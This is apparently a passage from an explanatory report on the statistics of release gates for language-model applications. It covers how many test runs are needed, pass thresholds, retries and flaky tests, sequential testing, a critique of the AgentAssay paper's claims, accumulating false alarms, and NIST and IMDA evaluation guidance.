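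The number of runs to plan for depends on the smallest drop that would change the decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points at the 5% significance level, each build needs about

$$k = \frac{7.85 \times 2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. For the 100-test suite, that is nine runs of each build for a three-point drop and four for a five-point drop. Bjarnason and colleagues' larger suite needed only two runs of each agent to detect five points, at its typical spread. An imperfect judge raises these numbers. If it shrinks every difference to 60% of its true size, as in the earlier example, the team needs nearly three times as many runs.

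### Four threshold calculations

These calculations assume that every test has the same chance of passing and that the tests are independent. On a fixed suite whose tests differ in difficulty, scores vary somewhat less than calculated.

Maiorano's gate required 80% task success, which at one stage meant passing at least 85 of 106 tests. A build with a true success rate of 85% would do so about 93% of the time, so the gate would wrongly stop it in about 7% of runs. A build with a true rate of 75% would get through about 13% of the time.

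A build whose true pass rate is exactly at the threshold passes the gate about half the time. With a 90% threshold and 100 tests, it passes 58% of the time, because a score of exactly 90% counts as a pass. Adding tests brings this figure closer to 50% and reduces the margin above the threshold that a build needs to pass reliably. To pass 95% of the time, a build needs a true rate of about 94% with 100 tests, but only about 91.5% with 1,000.

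A gate can require every test to pass. If each of 100 tests is 99% reliable, all of them pass in $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of runs. For the whole suite to pass 95% of the time, each test would have to be 99.95% reliable. Few tests of free-text answers are that reliable, so this rule suits a short list of tests for severe harms better than a whole suite.

**Proof of safety.** A build that is only 95% safe has a $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, chance of passing 59 tests in a row, so a team needs at least 59 passes with no failures to show at least 95% safety with 95% confidence. If one test fails, the team needs 93 tests in total. With no failures, showing 99% safety at the same confidence takes 299 tests, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995.

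This last rule is so strict that it often rejects good builds. A build that is truly 98% safe, comfortably better than the requirement, passes all 59 tests only 30% of the time. The tests also have to be different questions, because asking one question 59 times shows only that the build handles that question.

The number of tests needed to detect rare failures is easy to underestimate. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA's Starter Kit puts the figure at roughly 10,000 in a footnote, but that many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing even one failure.

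### Comparing with the last build

A fixed threshold does not account for the application's earlier performance. A build that scores 91% passes a 90% threshold even if the previous build scored 97%. The usual remedy is to limit how far a new build's score can fall below the previous one's.

On the 100-test suite with one run of each build, a three-point margin would block an equally good build 13% of the time, and a five-point margin 4% of the time. But the wider margin lets more regressions through, since a build that is truly five points worse will pass about half the time.

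Small losses can also accumulate. If five builds in a row each lose two points, every build stays within a three-point margin of the one before, but the application ends up ten points worse. Comparing each build with a fixed reference version prevents this. The highest recorded score is a poor reference, because the best of ten runs of the same build is typically more than three points above the build's true rate on this suite.

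### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A score slightly above or below a threshold is weak evidence that the true pass rate is on the same side. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes a rule that accounts for this uncertainty. The gate calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate, passes the build if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". The table shows the rule's results when 90% of attempts pass and the threshold is 85%.

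| Passes | Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% | Pass |

The third interval is barely above the threshold, and 179 passes would have been inconclusive. A build with a true pass rate of 90% would therefore pass the gate little more than half the time with 200 attempts.

Bhardwaj's gate sends inconclusive builds to a person. The accompanying software reports them to the pipeline with a separate code, which a team can configure as a warning instead of a failure. If nobody has to respond to the warning, the build ships anyway. Jarmak likewise distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping anything, from an effective gate, which is connected to the point of release.

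A team might reasonably release a wording change in a low-risk application when the test result is inconclusive. If safety tests are inconclusive, it should hold the build, because running too few tests always gives an inconclusive result and would otherwise let the build through.

### Retries, strict repetition and flaky tests

The simplest response to a failed test is to run it again and accept a pass. The next table shows the effect on the 100-test example when each test gets up to three attempts. In the last column, a new build has made each of the 80 reliable tests fail one time in ten.

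| How the suite counts a pass | Original build | Less reliable build |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, or the average of three | 90% | 82% |
| Any of three attempts passes | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| All three attempts pass | 82.5% | 60.8% |

Retrying failed tests and counting any later pass raises the original build's score by 7.5 points and hides almost all of the regression. The hidden failures are intermittent, and customers will still encounter them. Requiring all three attempts to pass makes the same regression look much larger, but a threshold set for single attempts would then block nearly every build.

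How a gate counts repeated attempts can decide whether a system is released. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 on nano-agent solved 63.5% of tasks in a single attempt, 76.2% when at least one of five attempts had to succeed and 49.1% when all five had to succeed. A gate with a 70% threshold would release it only if retries were allowed. Jarmak advises choosing the measure whose definition of failure is closest to that of the deployed system.

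Teams testing ordinary software have long dealt with flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code. Research that Bhardwaj cites puts flaky failures at 2% to 16% of all test failures in large software projects. Teams often re-run a failed test automatically, which makes some sense when the cause is outside the product, such as an overloaded test machine. But flaky failures can also come from faults in the product, such as two parts of a program that sometimes finish in the wrong order, and retries hide those too.

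When a language-model application's test results vary between runs, the cause is usually the application itself. A retry is harmless if a network failure kept the request from reaching the model, and the pipeline should record the attempt as a network failure. If the application gave a wrong answer, the pipeline should keep that result and record the retry as a second one.

The same bias applies to whole runs. The build with a true rate of 75% had a 13% chance of passing Maiorano's 80% threshold. If its developers can run the gate up to three times and accept any pass, the chance rises to 34%.

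### Stopping early with a sequential test

A team can run fewer attempts by stopping once the evidence is clear. But checking an ordinary significance test after every attempt would produce too many false alarms, as the experiment with repeated anchor checks showed. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, sets its limits so that a team can check after every trial (here, one attempt at one test) without producing too many false alarms.

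1. Choose an acceptable pass rate, say 90%, and an unacceptable one, say 80%.
2. Choose the risks. Here the test may fail a 90% build 5% of the time and pass an 80% build 10% of the time.
3. Start a running total at zero. After each trial, add the logarithm of how likely that result is at 80% divided by how likely it is at 90%. A pass adds $\ln(0.8/0.9)$, or −0.118, and a failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or 0.693.
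4. Pass the build if the total falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95)$, or −2.25. Fail it if the total rises to $\ln(0.90/0.05)$, or 2.89. Otherwise, run another trial.

Twenty passes in a row are enough to pass a build, and five failures in a row are enough to fail it. When results are mixed, one failure offsets about six passes.

Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 trials for the test, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from the formulas.) A test with a fixed number of trials and the same risks needs about 100, nearly twice as many. A build at 85% needs about 80 trials on average and can get either verdict. A team that can't run an unlimited number of trials needs a cap and a rule for builds that reach it, such as human review.

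The pipeline should draw tests in random order. If it always started with the 80 tests that the build never fails, it would reach 20 straight passes and stop before running any of the 20 unstable ones.

The calculation also assumes that the acceptable rate is known. If the team has to estimate the old build's rate as well, the test needs more trials. Bhardwaj's formula for comparing two builds gives 215 trials of each for a fixed-size test to detect a fall from 90% to 80% with the same risks.

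### What AgentAssay's experiments tested

AgentAssay is open-source software that combines the three-way verdict, the sequential test and several other ways to reduce the number of trials. In March 2026, Bhardwaj reported 7,605 trials with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on e-commerce, customer support and coding tasks. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials on average instead of 100.

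The motivation is cost, since Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each with a complex agent, at $5 to $15 per attempt, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. The experiments used much shorter tasks, and 100 trials cost 29 cents on average. At that price, the same check of 50 scenarios would cost about $14. A team should work out its own cost per attempt before deciding that repetition is too expensive.

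The 78% saving is a best case because every trial in the comparison passed. An unbroken series of passes always reaches the limit at the same point, so the number of trials was always 22. For a build that fails one time in ten, the saving would be closer to half. The experiment also can't show that the test meets its stated error rates, because it included no bad builds. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation.

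AgentAssay describes a statistical test that compares the average "behavioral fingerprints" of two versions of an agent. A fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers describing one attempt, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how much it cost. Bhardwaj reports that the test detected changes 86% of the time when pass/fail testing detected none.

The pass rate was 100% throughout, so pass/fail testing had nothing to detect. The fingerprints measured differences in behaviour, which may be harmless or even welcome. A build that gives the same answers in fewer steps would trigger the alarm. The description of the experiment mentions no deliberate change between the versions it compared. If there was none, 86% is the false alarm rate. (The text gives 79% in one place and 86% in another.) A fingerprint could still usefully prompt an engineer to look at a build, but these results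 don't justify using one to block a build.

The claimed saving of 100% comes from analysing stored records without running the agent. That can work for checking whether old answers contained a citation, but not for a release gate, because a new build has no records until someone runs it, as Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. Reusing the old build's records is sound if the judge and the hosted model have not changed, and it halves the number of new trials.

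Another proposed saving is to start the sequential test with credit for the previous version's results. Bhardwaj notes that this preserves the error rates only if the two versions have similar pass rates. But a regression test has to find out whether they do, and a good record from the old version makes it easier for a worse new one to pass.

The rule for comparing two builds can also catch only about half of the regressions whose true size is exactly $\delta$, the smallest drop that matters. It declares a regression only if the drop is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least $\delta$. When the true drop is exactly $\delta$, the observed drop will be smaller than $\delta$ about half the time, however many trials there are. Bhardwaj is therefore mistaken in arguing that, with enough trials, the rule will catch such a drop at least 90% of the time. A team that wants to catch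 ten-point drops reliably should set $\delta$ below ten points, for example to five.

### How false alarms accumulate

A 5% risk of a false alarm on each merge accumulates quickly for a team that merges often. If nothing is wrong with any of the builds, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% after 20 merges and 86% after 38, the number of runs in Maiorano's study. After 100 merges it is more than 99%, with five false alarms expected.

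False alarms draw developers' attention away from real ones. Suppose five of 100 merges contain a real regression, and the gate catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good merges. It will raise four or five real alarms and about the same number of false ones. Developers who find that half the alarms are false may start to ignore them.

Testing each scenario separately makes a false alarm more likely within a single build. With 50 scenarios, each tested at the 5% level, an unchanged build has a 92% chance of failing at least one. AgentAssay uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sorts the scenarios by their p-values (the chance of a drop at least that large if nothing has changed). To count as a failure, the smallest p-value must be at or below 5%/50, or 0.1%, the next at or below 5%/49, and so on until one exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm for that build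 at or below 5%.

The correction makes real faults harder to detect. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 trials per scenario in a typical pipeline. If a scenario passed all 30 trials with the old build, it would have to fail nine of 30 with the new one for an exact test to reach the 0.1% level. Testing the average over the whole suite first, then using the separate scenarios to diagnose the fault, avoids much of this loss of sensitivity.

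To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over 100 merges, the team would have to lower the risk per merge to 0.05%, which takes about 2.4 times as many trials for the same chance of catching a regression. Repeating the test after an alarm, and blocking the build only if it fails again, takes fewer trials. If the results are independent, this cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% per merge, which gives a 22% chance of at least one false alarm over 100 merges. It also lowers the chance of catching the regression from 90% to 81%. This may be worthwhile if the team decides on it in advance and allows only one repeat.

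False releases accumulate as well. Suppose a fault has lowered an application's true rate to 75%, and the developers merge ten unrelated changes without fixing it. Each build has a 13% chance of passing the 80% threshold, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 75%. A gate should record recent near misses, because several scores just below the threshold are stronger evidence of a fault than one alone.

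### What official guidance advises

US guidance on this subject is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. NIST released another draft in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says this draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. That is closer to what an application team needs than a general benchmark.

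NAAIMES, the international network's guidance on automated evaluation, excludes the interpretation of results, so it has no rule for turning a score into a release decision.

In its Starter Kit, published in January 2026, Singapore's IMDA says that automated evaluators should supplement expert human judgement, not replace it, especially when the stakes are high. It says experts should check a smaller sample to see whether the evaluator works as intended. It also recommends reading the failed cases, since a very low score can come from a faulty evaluator.

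IMDA recommends running the tests several times, reporting the average, minimum and maximum, and avoiding confident conclusions if the results fluctuate a lot. A team with a small budget can run the full suite once and repeat only a targeted part, such as prompts that drew borderline unsafe answers, which is an efficient way to find unstable tests. But if the team replaces a failure on the first attempt with a pass on the second, it is retrying until it passes.

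If results vary too much, IMDA suggests lowering the temperature or making the application's instructions more precise. Lowering the temperature may not help, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting it to zero did not reduce variation between runs.

IMDA suggests test suites of at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Thirty safety results without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the application is at least 90% safe on questions of that kind. With 200 such results, the figure rises to about 98.5%. The smaller suites are large enough to find common faults but too small to support a 95% threshold.

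IMDA describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. With that many prompts, chance moves the score of an application near the threshold by about half a percentage point. But the threshold still allows 80 unsafe responses, so Litmus also requires investigation of even one failure in a high-stakes category, such as harmful specialised advice, whatever the overall score.

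IMDA also tells teams to set thresholds before testing. Teams may adjust a threshold afterwards if they document the evidence for the change, for example that the remaining failures are more or less serious than expected. A narrow miss isn't evidence of that kind, because lowering a threshold from 90% to 88% to pass a build that scored 89% has much the same effect as re-running the suite until the build passes.
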